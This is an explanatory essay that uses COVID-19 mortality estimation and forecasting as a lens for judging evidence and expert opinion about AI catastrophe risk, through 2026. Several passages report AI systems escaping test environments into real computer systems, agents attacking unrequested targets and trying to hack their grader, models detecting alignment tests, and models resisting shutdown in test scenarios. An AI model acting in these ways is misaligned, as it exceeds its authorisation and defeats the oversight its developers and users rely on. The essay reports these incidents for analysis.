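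On 3 March 2020, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, announced that about 3.4% of people with reported COVID-19 cases had died. Previous estimates had been about 2%, according to KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*. He added that seasonal flu kills far fewer than 1% of those infected. This was a bad comparison because it set deaths among reported COVID-19 cases against deaths among all flu infections.

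The WHO got 3.4% by dividing 3,110 deaths by 90,893 reported cases. The epidemiologists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General’s comments* saw two errors in this. People who die of COVID-19 usually do so two or three weeks after falling ill, so many of the patients counted had not yet had time to die, which made the disease look milder than it was. But most mild infections were never counted, which made it look deadlier. John Edmunds, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said the division would "almost certainly" give the wrong answer unless the two errors happened to cancel.

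The experts could not yet say how large the errors were. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh mentioned studies suggesting that the 3.4% fatality figure was about ten times too high, which would have made the virus about as deadly as some strains of flu. Christl Donnelly's group put deaths at 1% of infections, and she expected the 3.4% figure to rise. In *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19*, Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) calculated values from 0.6% to 4.2% for 5 March, depending on whose cases they counted, and advised considering a range from 0.25% to 3%. That range runs from the fatality rate of a severe flu to roughly that of the 1918 pandemic.

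The first good count of infections came from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship that Japan held in quarantine with 3,711 people on board. By 20 February, testing had found 619 infections, 318 of them in people without symptoms. Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, could therefore include infections that a hospital would have missed. After correcting for patients who might still die, they estimated that the virus killed 1.3% of the people it infected on board. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.38% to 3.6%, because only seven people had died.

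Cruise passengers are older than the general population, so this figure did not apply to a whole country. To adjust it, the researchers calculated how many of the ship's patients would have died at the rates China was then reporting for each age group. They got about 15 deaths, or 5% of the patients with symptoms, while their own corrected estimate for the ship was 2.6%. This suggested that the Chinese rates were about double the true ones. Halving China's overall death rate of 2.3% gave about 1.2% for people with symptoms, and including infections without symptoms lowered it to about 0.6%.

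That estimate appeared on 26 March, and later data revealed an error in it. Russell and colleagues had put the death rate for infected passengers aged 70 and over at 6.4%. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the count after the last death, in April, as 11 out of 330, or 3.3%, though a few of the dead had no recorded age.

To learn the rate in a general population, researchers needed antibody surveys, which look for signs of past infection in people who may never have seen a doctor. One of the first, conducted by Stanford researchers in April 2020, made the dispute worse. They tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, found antibodies in 50 of them (1.5%), and inferred a fatality rate of only 0.12% to 0.2%. But the test had also been positive for 2 of 401 samples known to contain no antibodies. With so few samples, the true false positive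 rate could have been anywhere from almost zero to above 1.5%, so possibly hardly any of the 50 had been infected. The researchers had also recruited through Facebook advertisements, which gave people who suspected they had been infected a reason to volunteer.

Spain's national survey avoided both problems. It sampled households at random and tested more than 60,000 people, of whom about 5% had antibodies. When infection is that common, a few false positives barely change the estimate. Dividing Spain's deaths by the number of infections estimated from the survey implied that the virus had killed roughly 1% of those infected.

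Within about four months of the WHO's announcement, epidemiologists had a fairly good estimate of the infection fatality rate in countries with older populations. It was between 0.5% and 1%, with enormous differences by age. The first figure had misled people by a factor of three or more, but experts identified its faults immediately and knew which data would fix them. Most governments couldn't wait for those data and decided on lockdowns while the highest plausible estimate was still about ten times the lowest.

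### Scoring the pandemic's forecasters

Outsiders could also score forecasters by comparing their predictions with recorded deaths. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which stored forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so nobody could later leave out the inaccurate ones. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

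*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of these models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, for every American state, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole. The forecasters had to give ranges as well as a best guess. A good scoring rule for ranges must penalize those that are too narrow and those that are needlessly wide.

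The Hub scored forecasts by the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the true number with probability 1 − *α*, the score is the width of the range, *u* − *l*, plus 2/*α* for every death by which the true number falls outside it. Suppose one team is 80% sure that a state will have between 400 and 600 deaths next week, and a more cautious team is 80% sure of 300 to 700. Then *α* is 0.2, and each death outside the range adds 10 points. If 500 people die, the first team scores 200 and the cautious team 400. If 650 die, the first team scores 200 + 10 × 50 = 700, and the cautious team still scores 400. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for many such ranges, narrow and wide, and the error of the best guess.

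Accuracy varied widely between models, and within the same model from one week or place to another. About a third of the models did worse than a naive baseline forecast of no change in deaths. An ensemble that combined all the eligible models was more accurate than any of them. Outsiders could use its forecasts without having to work out which team to trust.

The record also showed what the forecasters were bad at. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, found that models with good central predictions did not necessarily give good estimates of uncertainty. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that case forecasts were unreliable when people most needed them. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time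 did so less than half the time.

Death counts could not settle every question. Cramer and colleagues note that forecasts can change what they predict, since people who read that deaths will rise may stay at home, and then fewer die. No one could observe how many people would have died without a lockdown, either. Public health experts could therefore use outcome data to correct their errors about what the virus did far better than their errors about what governments should do. This may be why people still argue about school closures but hardly ever about the 3.4% figure.

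### Evidence about AI without outcome data

AI safety experts use capability tests, incidents, forecasting records and theoretical argument in place of outcome data. Each provides evidence about whether a catastrophe could happen, but none measures how often one would happen.

A capability test can show that an AI system can do something a catastrophe would require. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Tests are most reassuring when a system fails them, because a system that can't break into computers can't take control that way. This reassurance shrinks as systems pass more tests. But the experts' warning is about what a system might do with its abilities unasked, and passing a capability test doesn't show that. An AI system can also suspect that it is being tested, which a virus can't. In December 2026 the institute reported, in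 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment.

Incidents have the advantage that nobody staged them, as when the research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet in September. In some fields, experts can learn a great deal about large accidents from small ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers have never recorded an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but they can estimate how often one should occur because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size.

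Nobody has such a curve for AI. A model that escapes a restricted environment may have the fault that would later cause a catastrophe, or the incident may have little bearing on that risk. People therefore tend to interpret incidents according to what they already believed. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) discussed the recent incidents with Kaplan, who still thinks the people predicting doom are mistaken.

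AI safety experts still rely mainly on theoretical argument. In outline, the argument is that developers train AI systems by rewarding results they can measure, so a system might do well in training while pursuing something other than what its developers want. Whatever it pursued, being switched off would usually get in the way. If it were also more capable than the people supervising it, they might not be able to regain control. The argument can show that a catastrophe is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not how likely it is. People who believed the argument predicted that AI systems would sometimes resist shutdown, and some have in certain test scenarios. This supports an early step in the argument rather than its conclusion. Epidemiologists also relied on theory when they said in January 2020 that a virus spreads exponentially if each patient infects more than one other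 person, but they had already checked their theory against many earlier epidemics.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Many people have used AI chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there has been no catastrophe. A sceptic can fairly ask whether this record counts as outcome data.

Suppose that each year carries the same probability *p* of an AI catastrophe, independently of every other year. The chance of four years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁴. By the usual convention, a four-year record without a catastrophe excludes a value of *p* at 95% confidence if that value would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53. The record therefore excludes only annual probabilities above about 53%, and can't rule out a yearly risk of 50%, which would be intolerable. It would take 29 years without a catastrophe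 to exclude risks above 10%, and about three centuries to exclude those above 1%.

Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence for a lower risk. Four such years in a row would have a probability of 66% if the annual risk were 10%, and 96% if it were 1%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favour of the lower risk, so someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should now be about 59% confident in the lower one.

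Even that is generous, because the four trials were not alike. The systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, and the warning is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Similarly, driving heavier and heavier lorries over a bridge shows only that it can carry the loads so far. Someone who thinks the danger begins once AI systems can outwit their supervisors expected these four years to be quiet, as the sceptics did, so the quiet is no evidence against that view. Extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record that it had happened.

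Billions of conversations with chatbots are excellent evidence about how dangerous an ordinary conversation with today's chatbots is. But epidemiologists could learn more about the virus from seven deaths on a ship than anyone can learn about an AI catastrophe from four years without one.

### Forecasting records

That leaves forecasts, which Bregman bases his argument on. He asks readers to imagine one group of experts who say reasonable things but have been wrong for a decade, and another who say insane things but have been right. His example of the first group is Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. Bregman's example of the second group is Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, describes AI systems taking over their own development and, in 2030, killing most of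 humanity with biological weapons.

Bregman says the world is now five months ahead of that scenario. He cites a November 2026 investigation by the research group METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. In March, Anthropic's AI led 1% of the company's AI research tasks, and by August it led 26%.

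The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, leans towards scepticism about superintelligence but accepts the record on capabilities. He writes that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This record should change the mind of anyone who thought that AI had stalled. He thinks the best remaining arguments for scepticism concern how fast and how far AI will go, not whether it is heading in the direction that the worried people describe.

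How far the record supports a forecast of harm depends on what the listener doubted. The probability of a catastrophe is roughly the probability that AI reaches some dangerous level of ability, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose the record persuades someone to raise the first probability from 20% to 90%. Her estimate of the probability of catastrophe should then be four and a half times as high. But if she thinks that even an AI that capable has only one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe, her estimate will still be below one in a thousand.

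Forecasting AI looks like a case of fractionated expertise. According to Bregman, the people who got AI right looked at a graph of its progress and assumed the line would keep going up. That was a good method, and it took some courage when others were laughing. But it requires no understanding of what an AI system would do once it was beyond human control, and there is no rising trend in AI catastrophes to extrapolate. Bregman seems aware of this gap. When he asks why the world still feels normal, he grants the sceptics that the "crazy people" have been right about capabilities specifically.

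He also picked his two examples after the results were known. With so many people making predictions about AI, some were bound to do very well and others very badly. A fairer test would be to record everyone's forecasts in advance and check whether those who did best held a particular view about catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to this in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others "superforecasters", meaning people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI then achieved:

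| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The experts may have been less wrong because experts in any technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, rather than because they knew more about AI. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and this made them less accurate. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was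 0.01 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, which again suggests that extrapolation works well when there is a trend to extend.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short term gave different estimates of long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. This doesn't refute Bregman, since only some of the questions concerned AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be irrelevant to judging AI risk. A comparison using only the AI questions would test his argument better. But his argument requires short-term accuracy to indicate who is right about catastrophe, and no such link appeared in the one tournament designed to look for it.

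Some evidence on whether *AI 2027* is right about harm may arrive soon. In the scenario, researchers discover in autumn 2027 that the AIs are making their successor loyal to the AIs instead of to the company. If something like that happens, Kokotajlo will have been right about harm as well as capability. If AI reaches the abilities he describes and behaves well, that should count against him.

### Probabilities of extinction

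People who study AI risk often express it as a probability, although they have no outcome data. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate from physics. Someone forecasting extinction by AI has no past event that resembles it closely enough and no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so they have to rely on their own judgment. Those judgments differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to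 see on the chart. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions can't show that these estimates are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This affects few of her forecasts and barely worsens her score on each. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule.

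That number is so large partly because the two people in the calculation forecast different events. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so the scorer can compare answers one by one, and on the same assumptions about a hundred thousand would be enough. That is still far more than the 38 in this record.

This part of the argument is convincing, and it applies to low estimates too, since no feasible record could confirm the superforecasters' 0.38%. The policy conclusion is easier to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

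Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) said the essay misunderstood Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so people can assign one to an event that has never happened. Refusing to give a number doesn't help, because anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has an approximate number in mind. This is right about probability, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they deny that an official can justify a burdensome rule to the public with a number that its own author can't explain.

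A reader of the essay made the better reply that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to take away a freedom. The principle is reasonable, but a government that applied it strictly in March 2020 might have kept everything open until Spain had finished its antibody survey. Governments could at least expect that survey to happen. With AI, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might never arrive, or might come only from the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

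Another reader noticed that it is unclear which risk the probabilities measure. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action. Climate researchers can compare policies with a future without efforts to cut emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell them, so there is no obvious "do nothing" baseline. A forecaster who says 3% might mean the risk after a huge effort to prevent disaster, or the risk with no further effort. If the 3% assumes a huge effort, a government that relaxes because the number is small could bring about the disaster.

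Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because those events are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build up a record on them. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they believed this, they would want the safe transition to such systems to be a global priority. They set the forecast aside because the question defined human intelligence as performance in graduate exams, which reveals little about real work. That objection was fair in 2024, but it is weaker now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and leads a quarter of one company's own AI research tasks. By their own reasoning, governments now have a stronger case for preparing than they did then, and that case doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction.

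## Who is in the majority and who is warning from outside

In 2020, government agencies spoke for the public health profession, and experts who disagreed with them had to say so from outside. No agency speaks for AI researchers, so anyone who wants to know whether AI safety experts are a fringe has to count researchers' opinions. The answer depends a lot on which opinion is counted.

### The outsiders of 2020

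The computer scientist Scott Aaronson trusted the agencies at the start of the pandemic and regretted it. In his blog post *On “armchair epidemiology”* (30 March 2020), he recalls that a friend asked him on 4 February what to make of the coronavirus. He answered within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, though the virus was worth watching. In late March the friend wrote again that both her parents had COVID-19 and her father had needed emergency care.

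Aaronson decided he should have listened to people his usual sources mocked. They included the investor Balaji Srinivasan, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Some of the people who warned early about the virus also worry about AI, and it is tempting to trust their warnings about AI more because they were right about the virus.

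A commenter, David Karger, objected that Aaronson was counting only the correct predictions. Plenty of people with no reputation for reliability had said things about the virus, and some were bound to guess right. Aaronson replied that people who had been right when it was unpopular still deserved more trust than before, especially if they had been right for the right reasons. He added that he was multiplying the usual adjustment by about a thousand because the matter was so important. The reply to Karger is fair, but the multiplication seems to be a mistake. The importance of a pandemic is a good reason to look hard for reliable people, but it doesn't make one correct prediction about a pandemic better evidence of skill than an equally difficult correct prediction about a football match.

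Some of the early outsiders were experts themselves, and in February 2020 they were often quicker to raise the alarm than the experts inside the health agencies. When readers pointed out that plenty of experts had been alarmed in January, Aaronson agreed and named Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the biomedical researcher Michael Lin. He wrote that such people were almost never the ones "who had actual power at WHO or CDC".

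Two other comments on the post help explain why more people didn't speak up. At a faculty lunch in mid-February, one commenter suggested cancelling a physics conference, and the department chair accused the commenter of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone. Another worked out that about three million Americans might die, but told friends 30,000 because the higher number sounded crazy. People who see a danger will keep quiet or lower their estimates if they expect to be laughed at, so a lack of warnings is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

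By October 2020 the best-known outsiders were instead arguing for fewer restrictions. The Great Barrington Declaration, by three professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, proposed that people at low risk resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), dismissed the three as "fringe epidemiologists" in an email to Fauci. Rochelle Walensky signed the John Snow Memorandum, which opposed the declaration, and within about three months was running the CDC. In 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three professors, became director of the NIH.

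These appointments changed who spoke for the profession, but not what the virus had done. Someone who decided in February to trust outsiders over officials would have feared the virus more than the officials did, and by October, following the same rule, would have feared it less. The fact that a warning comes from outside is therefore very weak evidence about whether it is true.

### Asking AI researchers

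Worried AI experts have shown their numbers by signing public statements. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks. But a list of signatures can't show how many researchers read the statement and dismissed it. Finding that out requires a survey that includes people who didn't volunteer an opinion.

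AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI able to outdo people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

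Everyone who finished the survey estimated the risk of disaster twice, and AI Impacts used four versions of the question. One asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or to leave it powerless in a way just as lasting and severe. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

The respondents' other answers give reason not to take such numbers too literally. On average, they expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so two questions with nearly the same meaning produced answers 69 years apart. The earlier preprint of the study, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also reports that respondents expected AI to take 27 years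 to solve a long-open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help about three years after the forecast.

The 5% figure could be too high, because people who seldom work with probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "hardly any chance", and would have written 0.01% if they had thought about the difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges this worry. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were used to small probabilities, gave much lower estimates, which suggests that the worry may have some basis.

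### Who did not answer

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part. That is a respectable response rate for such a large survey, but the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. If everyone who didn't answer thought the risk was zero, the 38% to 51% of respondents who put it at 10% or more would make up only about 6% to 8% of the researchers contacted. That assumption is implausibly extreme, but applying the survey's result to everyone contacted still requires some reason to think that respondents resembled nonrespondents.

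AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that differences in who responded inflated its survey's estimates of AI risk. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over a question about extinction. Some groups were less likely to respond than others, but correcting for this wouldn't obviously lower the estimates. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

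The best reason to think that enthusiasts aren't keeping the median up comes from the respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Some answered "very little", meaning that they couldn't remember thinking about it, or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times. These people had no reason to spend a quarter of an hour promoting a belief about extinction, and their median was also 5%. The check is limited, however, because the respondents least open to suspicion of bias had also thought least about the question.

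A second survey, from 2024, came out only in September 2026. According to Alexander, it covered 1,580 researchers, and over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This may not be an increase from 2023, when one wording of the question had already produced 51%. Alexander thinks current numbers would probably be higher. That seems likely after the events of 2026, but nobody has run such a survey, so his guess shouldn't count for much.

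AI safety experts give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit for people who work on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, and a quarter said 50% or more. The question covered every cause, not only AI, so it doesn't match the one AI Impacts asked. Even so, the lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

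### September 2026

For years, people who thought AI researchers were secretly frightened had to rely on surveys and rumour. In the second week of September 2026, a number of researchers said publicly, under their own names, that they were frightened.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

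The slogan became better known than the argument. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, adds the charge that Anthropic in particular races to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible company.

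Coxon also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". Similarly, the person who calculated three million deaths told friends 30,000. Other people could immediately confirm or deny what Coxon said about his colleagues, unlike a prediction about the end of the decade.

Several insiders confirmed Coxon's claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within two hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements from current or recently departed employees of the leading companies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called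 Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there believed the same. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying that he didn't know what probability to put on extinction but thought humanity would be lucky, at the current pace, to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

Hinton also told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

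On Saturday 12 September, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

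Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company should give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Third, those governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting. By Monday, leaders of some of the other large AI companies had joined his call, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

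### What the critics answered

Some sceptics suspected that the warnings were advertising because of who pays the experts. Others accepted that the fear was sincere but still criticised it. Zeteo asked why people with "safety" in their job titles had taken so long to speak. This is partly unfair, because some of them had been speaking for years. Christiano, for example, had already said that the chance of doom was about even once AI systems reached human level. Zeteo also asked whether it was Hubinger's own job to produce the missing plan. That is a pointed question, but the situation is more worrying if the person responsible for a plan admits that he doesn't have one.

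In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who had spent years building and studying AI, traced the headlines to beliefs and habits of thought widespread in the technology world. On this view, a researcher's beliefs can be completely sincere and still give outsiders better evidence about her peers than about AI.

Gary Marcus complained that Coxon was a good witness to his colleagues' beliefs but a weaker one on the future of humanity, and the same distinction applies to the whole episode. After Hubinger, Wang and Turner replied, nobody could reasonably deny that serious fear was common inside the leading companies, but their replies added much less to the case that the fear was correct. The agents' attack itself, which happened in August or before, was better evidence for that because people could investigate it regardless of what anyone at Anthropic felt.

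### How far "minority" still fits

AI safety experts are not a fringe among AI researchers in claiming that AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and they may not have been one for a long time. In every round of the AI Impacts survey, which first ran in 2016, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or something similar has been at least 5%. If the answers mean what they appear to mean, the typical AI researcher in 2016 already thought her field carried a higher risk than she would have accepted on a flight. AI safety experts differed in that they said so in public and changed their careers because of it.

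AI safety experts are still in the minority in how much they worry. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or less to most versions of the question, and some well-known researchers think the danger is negligible. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. A summit with a median estimate of 25% doesn't represent the wider field, just as the three professors behind the Great Barrington Declaration didn't represent epidemiology.

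Support for particular policies also has to be counted separately. In the 2024 survey 72% wanted more priority for safety research, which most of them could support without giving anything up. Slowing down is harder to support, and in 2023 AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This is probably a real change of opinion, given what had happened in between. But the phrase covers both Amodei, who wants development to continue under supervision, and people who want it to end. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and a researcher could favour "slowing or stopping"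 but oppose that bill.

Most AI safety experts agree that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about what to do. The organisers of the February summit asked where the field should put more resources, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards doing less than at present on the danger of AI seizing power by itself, which is the one in the headlines. Similarly, experts who agreed about the fatality rate of COVID-19 disagreed about schools.

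The word "outside" also fits the AI warnings less well than it fit the COVID-19 warnings. In early 2020, most of the people with power over the response were calm. By September 2026, the people who were alarmed included the head of a frontier AI company, who could slow his own firm's work. Coxon had been an insider until that week and gave up the position to issue a warning. But both could still only petition governments, as Gottlieb had done in February 2020.

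### People who were already convinced

The gap between 5% and 25% has two obvious explanations. People who study the danger closely may discover that it is worse than it looks, or people who already think it is terrible may be the ones who choose to study it. Such selection into the field would affect how much an outsider should learn from a warning, even if every expert is honest and clever.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. When an expert warns her, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of the warning. The first expert, who has no prior commitment, would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, so the ratio is 4. His warning raises her odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

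The second expert joined the field because he was already convinced. He would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.85 if it were not. The ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so his warning raises the listener's probability from 10% to only 11%. He is less likely than the first expert to miss a real danger, but she learns almost nothing from his warning because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

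The same arithmetic makes Hubinger's reassurance valuable. He would stay silent with probability 0.05 if the danger were real and 0.15 if it were not, so his silence divides the odds of danger by three and lowers the listener's estimate from 10% to just under 4%. If he announced that alignment was turning out to be easy, outsiders should pay close attention.

Public health experts had less of this problem in 2020. People do become epidemiologists because they think disease matters, and those who work on pandemic preparedness have usually warned about pandemics in general for years. But few could have joined the field because of a belief about SARS-CoV-2 in particular. Epidemiologists also encounter new outbreaks regularly and don't predict a global disaster for most of them, so anyone can look up how often they raised false alarms. AI safety experts have had only one danger to warn about,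 so nobody can observe how they would behave if it didn't exist, and the 0.85 in the example has to remain a guess.

A survey by a researcher at a Cambridge fellowship programme shows how far apart the groups are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, and 111 answered. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, and asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings:

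| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most came from Field's own fellowship, so the first column describes a few people who had probably met each other. The last row is still striking because all three groups agree with it. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people overstate those risks. Some must have held both opinions, which are consistent with each other.

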